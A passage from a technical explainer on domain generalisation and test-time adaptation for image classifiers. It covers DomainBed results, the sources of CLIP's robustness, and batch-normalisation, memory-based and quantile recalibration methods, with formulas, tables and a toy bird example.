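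IRM assumes that relationships which hold across the training domains will also hold in new ones. Its standard test is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two classes. Colour predicts the class in two domains and points to the wrong class in a third. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can score at most 75%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn for testing and averaged the results. When they tuned IRM on the training domains, it scored 51.8%, no better than plain training's 52.0%. When they tuned both methods on labelled images from the held-out domain, IRM reached 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. IRM can therefore learn to use shape, the stable feature, but here finding the right penalty strength required labelled data from the new domain, which a developer wouldn't have.

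*Feature alignment* makes the features of different domains statistically similar. A method called CORAL matches their means $\mu$ and covariances $C$, which for two domains $a$ and $b$ adds a penalty of the form

$$\lambda\big(\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2+\lVert C_a-C_b\rVert_F^2\big).$$

Domain-adversarial training (DANN) aligns features across domains by training a second network to predict the domain from the features, while the main network learns features that make the domain hard to predict. Alignment assumes that each class is about as common in one domain as in another. If 10% of one hospital's slides contain tumours and 50% of another's do, a feature that detects tumours should have different averages at the two hospitals, but alignment penalizes that difference.

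*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the loss in whichever training domain is currently worst:

$$\min_\theta\max_d R_d(\theta).$$

The worst-domain loss is an upper limit on the loss for any mixture of the training domains, so group DRO suits deployments that only change the proportions of those domains. The limit doesn't cover haze thicker than any in training. Group DRO can also give too much weight to one difficult domain. On DomainNet, a dataset of six visual styles ranging from photographs to crude doodles, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 33.7% accuracy for group DRO and 41.2% for plain training. The doodles may have dominated the loss, although the experiment doesn't show this.

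### Averaging weights

Training usually ends with the last set of weights or the one that does best in validation. SWAD instead averages the weights from step $a$ to step $b$:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{b-a+1}\sum_{t=a}^{b}\theta_t.$$

The average tends to lie in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The hope is that a change of domain will hardly affect the loss either. SWAD chooses $a$ and $b$ by the loss on held-out source images, so it assumes that these images are a good guide to the target. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) compared SWAD with model parameter averaging (MPA), which starts averaging after a set number of steps. On images that the pretrained model had represented poorly, SWAD scored 51.1% and MPA 53.0%. They attribute the difference to SWAD overfitting its interval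 to the source domains.

WiSE-FT averages a pretrained model with its own fine-tuned version, using a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

WiSE-FT assumes that the pretrained weights already handle the target and that fine-tuning damages this ability. In *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the pretrained weights handle the target less well. They made CLIP partly forget DomainNet's styles by training it until a classifier could not tell DomainNet images from random noise, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. WiSE-FT still beat ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet-Sketch (40.0% to 34.7%), but did worse on ImageNet-A (9.4% to 15.0%) and ImageNet-R (43.0% to 52.6%). The comparison may be confounded, because some of the methods they tested add a new classification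 layer while ordinary fine-tuning keeps CLIP's text-based one.

### DomainBed

By 2020 there were dozens of algorithms for domain generalisation, but researchers had tested them with different networks, datasets and amounts of tuning. Some didn't explain how they chose their settings, and may have used the test domain to do so. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test suite of seven datasets, to compare plain training with eight of these algorithms on equal terms.

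DomainBed hides one domain, trains on the others and tests on the hidden one, then repeats this with each domain hidden in turn. Every algorithm gets 20 random settings of its adjustable values, such as the learning rate and penalty strength. One of three stated rules then picks the winner:

- highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains;
- highest average accuracy when each training domain is left out in turn;
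- highest accuracy on labelled images from the hidden domain, an "oracle" that shows what better selection might achieve but isn't a fair test.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new random choices and trained 45,900 networks in all. The table gives percentage accuracy under the first rule, with the oracle average for comparison.

| Algorithm | Colored MNIST | PACS (four visual styles) | Terra Incognita (camera traps) | DomainNet | Average of seven | Oracle average |
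|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 52.0 | 85.7 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 84.4 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 52.0 | 84.1 | 47.0 | 33.7 | 65.5 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 86.0 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| DANN | 51.5 | 84.6 | 48.4 | 38.4 | 66.4 | 68.2 |

No algorithm beat plain training's average by more than one point under any of the rules. Plain training also beat the best published averages on four datasets, including PACS, where the previous best was 84.5%. Some of that lead comes from a larger network and stronger augmentation, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge, so the lead doesn't show that the earlier methods were useless.

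The second rule did worse than the first, with an average of 63.8% for plain training. About four fifths of that gap comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, the choice of rule made little difference to plain training.

*ERM++* (2023) tuned plain training further, and the resulting baseline outperformed all the recent specialised methods on DomainBed. It also matched UniDG, which updates the model on test data. So even when an adaptation method improves on its own frozen baseline, better source training might have achieved the same gain without any target data.

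### Benchmarks with pretrained and multimodal models

Most recent methods start from CLIP, whose pretraining is itself a route to tolerance. For a batch of $B$ captioned pictures with image vectors $v_b$ and text vectors $t_b$, half of the loss that Crabbé and colleagues give for CLIP is

$$-\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(v_b,t_b)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\exp\big(\cos(v_b,t_{b'})/\tau\big)},$$

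where $\tau$ is a learned constant. This half rewards matching each picture to its own caption rather than to the others in the batch, and the other half matches captions to pictures. Nothing in the formula concerns domains. The approach relies on the web containing enough pictures like those the model will meet.

Teterwak and colleagues measured how much methods depend on this. Before any fine-tuning, they calculated the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for each test image and its vector for the correct label. They discarded the lowest-scoring images because many were mislabelled, then split the remaining images from five DomainBed datasets at a similarity of 0.21.

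| Method, starting from CLIP | All images | Well matched in pretraining | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| SWAD | 72.2 | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| MIRO + MPA | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| Reference model trained on the target domain too | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Here specialised methods beat plain fine-tuning by more than 12 points, unlike in the original DomainBed. But plain fine-tuning made CLIP worse, and the two leading methods both work by staying close to the pretrained model, CLIPood in its weights and outputs and MIRO in its internal features. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones.

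The split somewhat exaggerates the point. CLIPood drops by 27.6 points between the two groups, but even the reference model drops by 15.2, so about half of CLIPood's drop may reflect harder images. Terra Incognita is a clearer failure of pretraining. On all its images, CLIP without fine-tuning scored 33.2%, CLIPood 58.5% and the reference model 92.4%. The animals are recognisable, but CLIP did not learn to recognise them from web pictures and the other camera locations.

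In 2025, Son and colleagues found a similar pattern on a wider range of data. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, tested it on 33 other datasets and scored each by how much its images and class names differed from ImageNet's. Fine-tuning helped less as this score rose, with a correlation of −0.76. On the most distant datasets, every method that updated the whole model did worse than CLIP with no fine-tuning.

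Multimodal systems, which combine video with sound or other signals, now have a benchmark modelled on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 7,402 networks trained on 95 tasks in action recognition, machine fault diagnosis and sentiment analysis. It describes the gains over plain training as marginal and reports that no method wins consistently. For example, MBCD had the highest average on kitchen videos with sound but came last on motor faults, below plain training.

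The detailed results are more encouraging than that summary. A method called MOOSA adds side tasks, such as predicting one signal's features from another's. Its mean accuracy was 1.0 to 8.3 points higher than that of plain training in all ten comparisons with several source domains. The largest gain was on motor faults, where MOOSA raised accuracy from 69.9% to 78.2%, still far below the 99.9% of a model trained on the target domain. All the methods lost a lot of accuracy when a signal was corrupted or missing.

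### Why CLIP is robust

CLIP differs from ordinary ImageNet classifiers in several ways, any of which might explain its accuracy under natural shifts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues examined five possible explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They measured effective robustness, a model's accuracy under shift above what its ImageNet score predicts.

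| Possible cause | Test | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Earlier studies trained on random subsets of the same data | None |
| Text during training | CLIP and an ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs | None |
| Text prompts at test time | Over a hundred combinations of templates and class names | No more than mixing in random guesses |
| Contrastive loss | Image-only contrastive methods trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
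| Training distribution | YFCC's captioned pictures in place of ImageNet | Large gain |

To isolate the effect of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. A CLIP model trained on these pairs was no more robust than a classifier trained on the same photographs with class labels. Giving the CLIP model OpenAI's CLIP text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

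They also tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness with almost no language. They pretrained a network on YFCC's images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose title or description mentioned exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% that a CLIP model scored after training on all the captions. On this account, language helps mainly because captions let developers use varied images without labelling them by hand.

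Language may add a little robustness beyond what varied training data provides. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on controlled mixtures of photographs and drawings. Both became more robust as the mixture grew more varied, but CLIP was consistently the more robust of the two. The researchers suggest that richer captions may be the reason.

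### Removing the overlap with test data

If the training distribution explains CLIP's robustness, an obvious possible reason is that web data contains the test images or very similar ones. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

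They then removed these close matches and retrained CLIP. For each sketch in the test set, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION picture that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures and left a training set no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score only about 14%, so close matches explained little of CLIP's lead.

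However, the deletion left millions of other drawings in place. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, set out to remove the whole domain. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (such as sketches and paintings) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They found that at least 6.4% of the pictures in a similarly pruned training set from the 2023 study were still renditions. They then trained CLIP on only the 57 million LAION pictures classed as photographs. For comparison, they also trained it on random LAION samples and on mixtures of the same size, and they tested all the models on cleaned-up test sets.

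| Training data (57 million pictures) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. Even the remaining 17.8% may be slightly inflated, because the sorting was tuned for 98% precision and some renditions probably remained in the training data. Accuracy on photographs did not fall. Relative to its ImageNet accuracy, the photograph-only model was as robust to natural shifts such as ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2 as CLIP models trained on all of LAION. CLIP's advantage on unusual photographs therefore doesn't depend on training on drawings, though it may well depend on training on many kinds of photograph.

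### Coverage or generalisation

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude from the 2024 experiment that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalisation to new domains. This is a fair description of much of CLIP's accuracy on drawings, but experiments by Kempf and colleagues show that some generalisation is real. Their CLIP models scored 19.5% on sketches after training almost entirely on photographs. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no dedicated set of sketches, raised this to 30.1%. Including sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%, so the other styles alone closed about 43% of the gap between training on photographs and training with sketches.

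Training on some classes in a style did not always help the model recognize other classes in that style. When training included doodles of some classes, the model correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from those classes but only 1.7% of doodles from the others. Doodles shared fewer neurons with other styles, which suggests that the model learned to recognize them separately.

One reply to the charge of illusion is that a deployed system needs coverage, however it gets it. Users of a cartoon classifier don't care whether it generalised to cartoons or trained on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make the related point that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would start by collecting some. Coverage can also take fairly few examples from the new domain. In the 2024 study, models that had trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

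Including the target domain in the training data is a convincing answer to shift when developers can name that domain in advance and check that the data covers it. It doesn't help with a scanner that nobody has built yet, or with camera traps in places that few people photograph. Partial coverage can also do harm. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some of the test classes to the training data, accuracy on sketches of the other test classes fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. The model may have learned to assign every sketch to a class that had sketches in the training data. Adding sketches of classes outside the test raised accuracy to 36.9%.

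Accuracy under shift counts as tolerance whether it comes from coverage or generalisation. In a domain that the training data lacks, accuracy due to coverage should disappear, while accuracy due to generalisation should partly survive. A test on web-like images can't distinguish the two.

### Keeping information about the domain

Invariance methods are designed to remove all traces of the domain from a model's features, which can reduce accuracy. In the bird example, a classifier restricted to bill shape, the invariant feature, scores 93.3% in any weather. Brightness is misleading only if the classifier doesn't account for the weather, so one that uses brightness and is given the amount $h$ that the haze has added can set its threshold at $2+h$ and score 97.7%.

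*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tests this idea on PACS by giving the classifier a short description of each image's style, such as "a pencil sketch". This beat pooled training on most shifts, using features from CLIP and from two generations of DINO, a family of image-only models. The gain was marginal for the largest models, which may already represent style well enough. The descriptions cover all four styles, including the hidden domain's, so the method uses some information about that domain that pooled training lacks.

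Son and colleagues propose a compromise: the network's features keep information about the domain, but the final classification does not depend on it. They used a language model to generate 512 visual styles and an image generator to produce eight pictures of each. Their method, CLIP-DCA, trains one output of the image network to recognise these styles and another to recognise classes, and penalises any correlation between the two.

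An ablation tested the parts of the method on a CLIP model that had partly forgotten DomainNet. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 49.0% accuracy over the 33 datasets. Domain-adversarial training, which removes domain information from the whole image network, lowered this to 47.5%. Training the image network to recognize styles without separating the outputs gave 49.1%, and adding the separation gave 50.8%. The full method, which also trains the text network to recognize styles, reached 52.1%. Training the image network on domain information therefore helped little unless the classifier was also trained to discount that information. On the most distant datasets, the method reduced the harm from fine-tuning the original CLIP, but CLIP without fine-tuning was still more accurate.

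## Recomputing normalisation statistics

In the raven and gull example, a brightness classifier can adjust to the haze by re-centring on the average of each new batch. Many real networks can do something similar because they contain layers that subtract a stored average. Replacing the stored averages with averages computed from test images is one of the simplest forms of test-time adaptation. It needs no labels or gradient steps and does not change the learned weights.

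### The batch normalisation layer

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced these layers to speed up training. A batch normalisation layer works on each *channel* separately, where a channel is one feature measured at every position in an image. It transforms a value $x$ in two steps:

$$\hat x = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat x + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each channel also has a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. If $\gamma=\sigma$ and $\beta=\mu$, the layer returns its input, so normalising does not limit what the network can compute.

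During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are computed over all images and positions in the current batch. After training, the network switches to fixed values averaged over many training batches, because Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output for an image to be independent of the other images in its batch.

*BN adaptation* computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the test batch, so each prediction depends on the other images in the batch. Everything else, including $\gamma$ and $\beta$, stays the same. An earlier method, AdaBN, computed the statistics over the whole target domain. In 2020, *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak et al.) and *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy et al.) applied the idea to batches of corrupted images.

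### How a corruption moves the features

Suppose the bird classifier passes brightness $x$ through a normalisation layer before the final decision. In clear weather, brightness has mean 2 and variance 5, of which 1 comes from variation within each species and 4 from the difference between the two species. With $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, the layer outputs $(x-2)/\sqrt5$, and the classifier predicts "gull" when this output is positive. The output averages −0.89 for ravens and 0.89 for gulls.

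Haze then adds 2 to every brightness value. The stored mean is still 2, so the ravens' average output rises to 0 and the gulls' to 1.79. Half the ravens are now misclassified, and accuracy falls to 75%. A large balanced batch of hazy birds has mean 4 and variance 5. Normalising with these values gives $(x-4)/\sqrt5$, which returns the two species' averages to −0.89 and 0.89 and accuracy to 97.7%.

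The same thing happens whenever a corruption multiplies a channel by a positive number $a$ and adds a constant $b$. The batch mean becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation $a\sigma$, so

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Random noise is different because it makes the classes overlap. If noise with standard deviation 1 affected each bird's brightness, the best possible threshold would score 92.1%, and no choice of mean and variance could improve on that.

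In a deep network the displacement builds up from layer to layer. Nado and colleagues recorded the outputs of normalisation layers in a small network on CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to tiny images from ten classes. With stored statistics, many outputs fell outside the range seen in training. Recomputing the statistics brought them much closer to that range. Recomputing them only in the last normalisation layer gave worse results than not adapting, so correcting that layer alone can't make up for misaligned earlier layers.

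The toy example also shows a weakness of BN adaptation: it corrects for any rise in the batch average as if haze had caused it, even when the rise comes from extra gulls. Suppose a hazy batch contains only gulls. With the stored threshold of 2, the classifier gets nearly all of them right, because hazy gulls average 6. But the batch mean is also 6, so re-centring moves the gulls' average to the threshold, and accuracy falls to about 50%.

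### Measured gains

Schneider and colleagues let a ResNet-50 compute its statistics from all 50,000 ImageNet-C images with the same corruption and severity. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The network scores 76.1% on clean images, so the recovered share is

$$\frac{50.7-39.2}{76.1-39.2} = 31\%.$$

Few deployments would supply so many images with the same corruption. But batches of only eight images reached 48.6% when their statistics were combined with the stored ones.

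BN adaptation also helps networks that are already more robust to corruption, though by less. It raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix from 58.1% to 64.5%. The gain disappeared in networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures: the mean corruption error of one barely changed (51.7 to 51.6), and that of a larger one rose from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues also found that adaptation harmed a network pretrained on 300 million images. They suspect that the pretraining data already contained pictures resembling the corruptions, in which case the stored statistics would have worked better than those computed from a small test batch.

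Results on natural shifts are mixed. Schneider and colleagues reduced a ResNet-50's error from 63.8% to 59.9% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, but the error stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A. Nado and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% on ImageNet-V2, which closely repeats ImageNet's collection procedure. The stored statistics were still right for those images, so replacing them only added sampling error.

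A batch's average is also more useful when all its images share one shift. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all of ImageNet-C's corruptions and severities together, adaptation barely changed the error (61.1% to 60.9%). Mixing did less damage when Su, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation*, combined the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at full severity. Error fell from 43.5% to 33.8%, compared with 20.4% when each corruption came separately.

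### Batch size and blending

A small batch gives a poor estimate of the mean. In the bird example, the mean of $n$ random birds has variance $5/n$, so for four birds the standard deviation is 1.1. Most of this error comes from random variation in how many birds of each species the batch contains. If every batch of four contained two of each, the variance would be $1/n$ and the standard deviation 0.5. Su and colleagues argue that small batches fail in real networks for a similar reason, largely because they contain too few classes.

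One remedy is to blend the batch's statistics with the stored ones. Schneider and colleagues treat the source statistics as if they came from $N$ extra images. A test batch of $n$ images then gets a weight of $w = n/(N+n)$, and the source gets the rest:

$$\bar\mu = (1-w)\,\mu_S + w\,\mu_T, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_S^2 + w\,\sigma_T^2.$$

With $N=0$, the model uses only the test batch's statistics, while a very large $N$ gives back the frozen model. The suggested $N$ for batches under 32 images is between 8 and 128. Blending the training statistics with those of a single corrupted image reduced ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 71.4, whereas without blending it took about eight images to beat the frozen model.

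Blending gives up some of the accuracy gain on balanced batches but reduces the loss on unbalanced ones. If $N=n$ in the bird example, the threshold for a balanced hazy batch is 3 and accuracy is 92.0%, a recovered share of 75%. For the batch of hazy gulls, the threshold is 4 instead of 6, and accuracy is 97.7% instead of 50%.

(Strictly, pooling two groups with different means also adds to the variance. Su and colleagues include the missing term, $\alpha(1-\alpha)(\mu_S-\mu_T)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the source.)

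The other remedy is a running average over test batches,

$$\mu_t = m\,\mu_t^{\text{batch}} + (1-m)\,\mu_{t-1},$$

and likewise for the variance. A small $m$ brings in more images and more classes but responds slowly when the shift changes. Su and colleagues choose $m$ according to batch size. Their full method then blends the running average with the source statistics, and relies more on the source in layers where the two differ most. That seems backwards, since those are the layers with the most to correct, but they argue that it keeps the network stable, and they cap the source's weight at one half.

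They compared these options on CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class version of CIFAR-10-C. The table gives percentage error at the highest severity, with classes in random order and corruptions presented one after another.

| Statistics | 200 images | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored (frozen baseline) | 46.5 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Current batch only | 35.5 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 52.7 | 73.2 | 98.9 |
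| Blend of source and batch | 35.4 | 35.8 | 35.9 | 37.1 | 39.2 | 41.9 |
| Running average | 35.5 | 35.9 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 41.2 | 52.8 |
| Running average blended by layer | 34.6 | 36.1 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 36.3 | 39.3 |

With one image per batch, BN adaptation does no better than random guessing among 100 classes. The mean and variance can still be computed, because a single image supplies many positions per channel. But subtracting an image's own mean makes each channel's average the same for every image, which removes the information about how strongly each feature is present. On ImageNet-C, the method was already slightly worse than the frozen baseline at a batch size of four (83.1% error against 82.0%).

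### Class-ordered streams

Large batches don't help if they contain only a few classes. A car on a motorway sees mostly other cars, and consecutive video frames usually show the same object. Zhao, Chen and Xia (2023), in *DELTA*, simulated such streams by splitting each class at random among ten consecutive stretches of the stream. A concentration factor $\rho$ controls the split, and a smaller $\rho$ packs more of each class into the same stretch. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-100-C with batches of 200. (LAME, in the last row, corrects only the network's outputs.)

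| Method | Random order | $\rho=1.0$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 53.5 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| BN adaptation | 64.6 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 35.2 |
| LAME | 50.8 | 60.3 | 61.8 | 65.4 |

The source model scores 78.9% on clean images, so BN adaptation's recovered share falls from 44% in random order to −72% at $\rho=0.1$. Both cases use the same images and corruptions in a different order.

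The effect also appears in real video. Zhao and colleagues built a stream of 49,006 segments from 1,686 YouTube videos and tested a network trained on photographs of the same 21 kinds of object. BN adaptation reduced the network's accuracy on the stream from 74.0% to 51.4%.

Unequal class frequencies alone did little harm. BN adaptation still scored 64.3% on CIFAR-100-C when the rarest class was a tenth as common as the most common class but the images arrived in random order. The bird example is more fragile because it has only two classes and one feature. With 100 classes, a moderately unbalanced batch still contains a broad mixture of them.

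### Longer and more balanced memories

Using a running average of the statistics recovers most of the accuracy lost when the stream is ordered by class, because the classes even out over many batches. In another of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons on CIFAR-100-C, BN adaptation scored 64.3% in random order and 27.3% on a class-ordered stream. With running averages, it scored 64.8% and 63.5%.

DELTA itself uses *batch renormalisation*, which normalises with the current batch and then corrects the result:

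$$v^* = \frac{v-\mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}\,r + d, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}, \quad d = \frac{\mu_{\text{batch}}-\mu_{\text{run}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}.$$

Substituting $r$ and $d$ gives $v^*=(v-\mu_{\text{run}})/\sigma_{\text{run}}$, so batch renormalisation gives exactly the same output as normalising with running averages. The two differ only when a method also takes gradient steps, as Tent does. Batch renormalisation treats $r$ and $d$ as constants, but its gradient accounts for the batch's own mean and variance. With plain running averages the gradient ignores these statistics, so steps can keep enlarging parameters whose effect the normalisation then cancels. With test data in random order, Tent scored 21.8% with plain running averages and 68.8% with batch renormalisation.

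Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, avoid using the current batch at all. Their network classifies one image at a time and by default uses the stored statistics. It departs from them only when the image's own mean $\tilde\mu$, taken over $L$ positions, is too far from the stored mean $\bar\mu$ to be chance:

$$\mu = \bar\mu + \psi\!\left(\tilde\mu-\bar\mu;\ \alpha\frac{\bar\sigma}{\sqrt L}\right),$$

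where $\psi(u;\lambda)$ moves $u$ towards zero by $\lambda$ and returns zero if $u$ is within $\lambda$ of it. They set $\alpha=4$. If a channel has a stored mean of 2, a standard deviation of 2 and 64 positions, then $\lambda=1$. An image with mean 2.8 keeps the stored value, while one with mean 5 gets a corrected mean of 4. The variance has a similar rule.

NOTE also updates the stored statistics, using a memory of 64 images balanced by predicted class. Once the memory is full, a new image from an under-represented class replaces a random one from the largest class. If the new image belongs to the largest class, it may replace another image of that class, with a probability that falls as more images of the class arrive. After every 64 test images, the network updates its running averages from the memory and takes one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to reduce prediction entropy.

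On CIFAR-10-C, NOTE had an error of 21.1% on class-ordered streams and 17.6% on randomly ordered ones. Its error on the class-ordered streams was 15.1 points lower than that of LAME, the strongest earlier method. But NOTE adds its modified layers to the network during training, so some of that lead could come from the trained network's tolerance of corruption rather than from test-time adaptation.

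The memory is balanced using predicted classes, so inaccurate predictions make it less balanced. CIFAR-100-C has 100 images per class, but when Zhao and colleagues ran the frozen model on images with Gaussian noise, it predicted its most frequent class 956 more times than its least frequent one. BN adaptation with running averages reduced the difference to about 122, so a memory should work better once the statistics have improved.

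RoTTA, the method in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023), likewise starts from the source statistics and updates them from a class-balanced memory, but also takes into account how old each image is and how uncertain its prediction was. *BP-TTA* (2026) points out that a batch drawn entirely from memory lags behind when domains change often. Its method starts from the incoming batch, drops surplus images of common classes and adds stored images of rare ones.

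### Correcting the outputs alone

Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, found that existing adaptation methods worked well only in narrow conditions and could fail catastrophically when their settings came from a different scenario. Their alternative, LAME, leaves the whole network alone and adjusts its predictions for the current batch. It tries to keep each prediction close to the original while giving similar labels to images with similar features. If $q_{ic}$ is the network's probability that image $i$ belongs to class $c$, and $w_{ij}$ measures the similarity of images $i$ and $j$, LAME repeats the update

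$$p_{ic} \leftarrow \frac{q_{ic}\exp\!\big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{jc}\big)}{\sum_k q_{ik}\exp\!\big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{jk}\big)}$$

until the predictions settle. Suppose the network gives a bird a 60% chance of being a raven, but its two nearest neighbours, each with weight 1, are both 90% likely to be gulls. One update changes the first bird to 77% gull.

In Zhao and colleagues' results, LAME shows almost the opposite pattern to BN adaptation. It loses accuracy in random order and gains more as the order gets stronger, because neighbours in an ordered batch are more likely to share a class. LAME therefore exploits the structure of the stream, and its gain does not show whether the network handles the corruption better. LAME can also be sensitive to its settings. Its error in random order was 49.2% in Zhao and colleagues' test, but Su and colleagues report 98.5% for the same dataset and batch size.

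### Layer normalisation and quantile recalibration

Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and represent each patch by a vector of features, mostly use *layer normalisation*. The formula looks the same as before, but the mean and variance come from the features of a single patch:

$$\hat x_k = \frac{x_k-m}{\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad m=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^d x_k, \qquad s^2=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^d (x_k-m)^2.$$

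Layer normalisation works the same way in training and in use, regardless of the rest of the batch. It stores no statistics to replace, so BN adaptation doesn't apply. It cancels a corruption that raises all of a patch's features equally, but not one that raises some features more than others.

*Group normalisation*, which computes statistics over groups of channels within one image, also does not depend on the batch. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation had a mean corruption error of 72.4, compared with 76.7 for the frozen batch-normalised version and 62.2 for the adapted one. When corruptions were shuffled together, it had a lower error than both, at 57.3%. Avoiding batch statistics therefore gives some tolerance to corruption, but less than adaptation gives when a batch shares one corruption.

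Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, extend the idea of realigning features to all these architectures. Before deployment, they run 10,000 training images through the network and record the percentiles $p^S_0,\dots,p^S_{100}$ of each channel after normalisation. At test time they compute the same percentiles $p^T_j$ for the current batch and map each value across:

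$$x \mapsto p^S_j + \frac{x-p^T_j}{p^T_{j+1}-p^T_j}\,\big(p^S_{j+1}-p^S_j\big) \quad\text{for } p^T_j \le x < p^T_{j+1}.$$

For example, a value halfway between the batch's 30th and 31st percentiles becomes the value halfway between the source's 30th and 31st. With enough data, this mapping corrects any distortion that keeps a channel's values in the same order, whereas matching the mean and variance corrects only scaling and shifting.

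The source's minimum and maximum are hard to estimate, because 10,000 images will contain more extreme values than a batch of 128. Mehrbod and colleagues therefore estimate them by averaging over many samples of 100 values. In one ablation on ImageNet-C, this raised accuracy from 30.8% to 33.7%, while clipping extreme values reduced it to 3.4%.

The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 with batches of 128.

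| Source model | Frozen | BN adaptation | Quantile recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 19.4 | 32.5 | 33.7 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 32.6 | – | 36.2 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained on a larger dataset | 40.6 | – | 45.6 |
| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet only | 24.6 | – | 29.0 |

For the batch-normalised network, using the full shape of the distribution recovers only 1.2 points more than using the mean and variance. The gain of about four or five points for transformers is more useful. Quantile recalibration can also do harm under mild corruption. At severity 1 it reduced the group-normalised network's accuracy from 70.6% to 69.0%, though there was no loss with batches of 512.

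Class-ordered streams should cause at least as much trouble for quantile recalibration. If a batch contained only gulls, the method would stretch their brightness over the whole range of the training data, so the darker half would look like ravens.

### Recomputed and stored statistics

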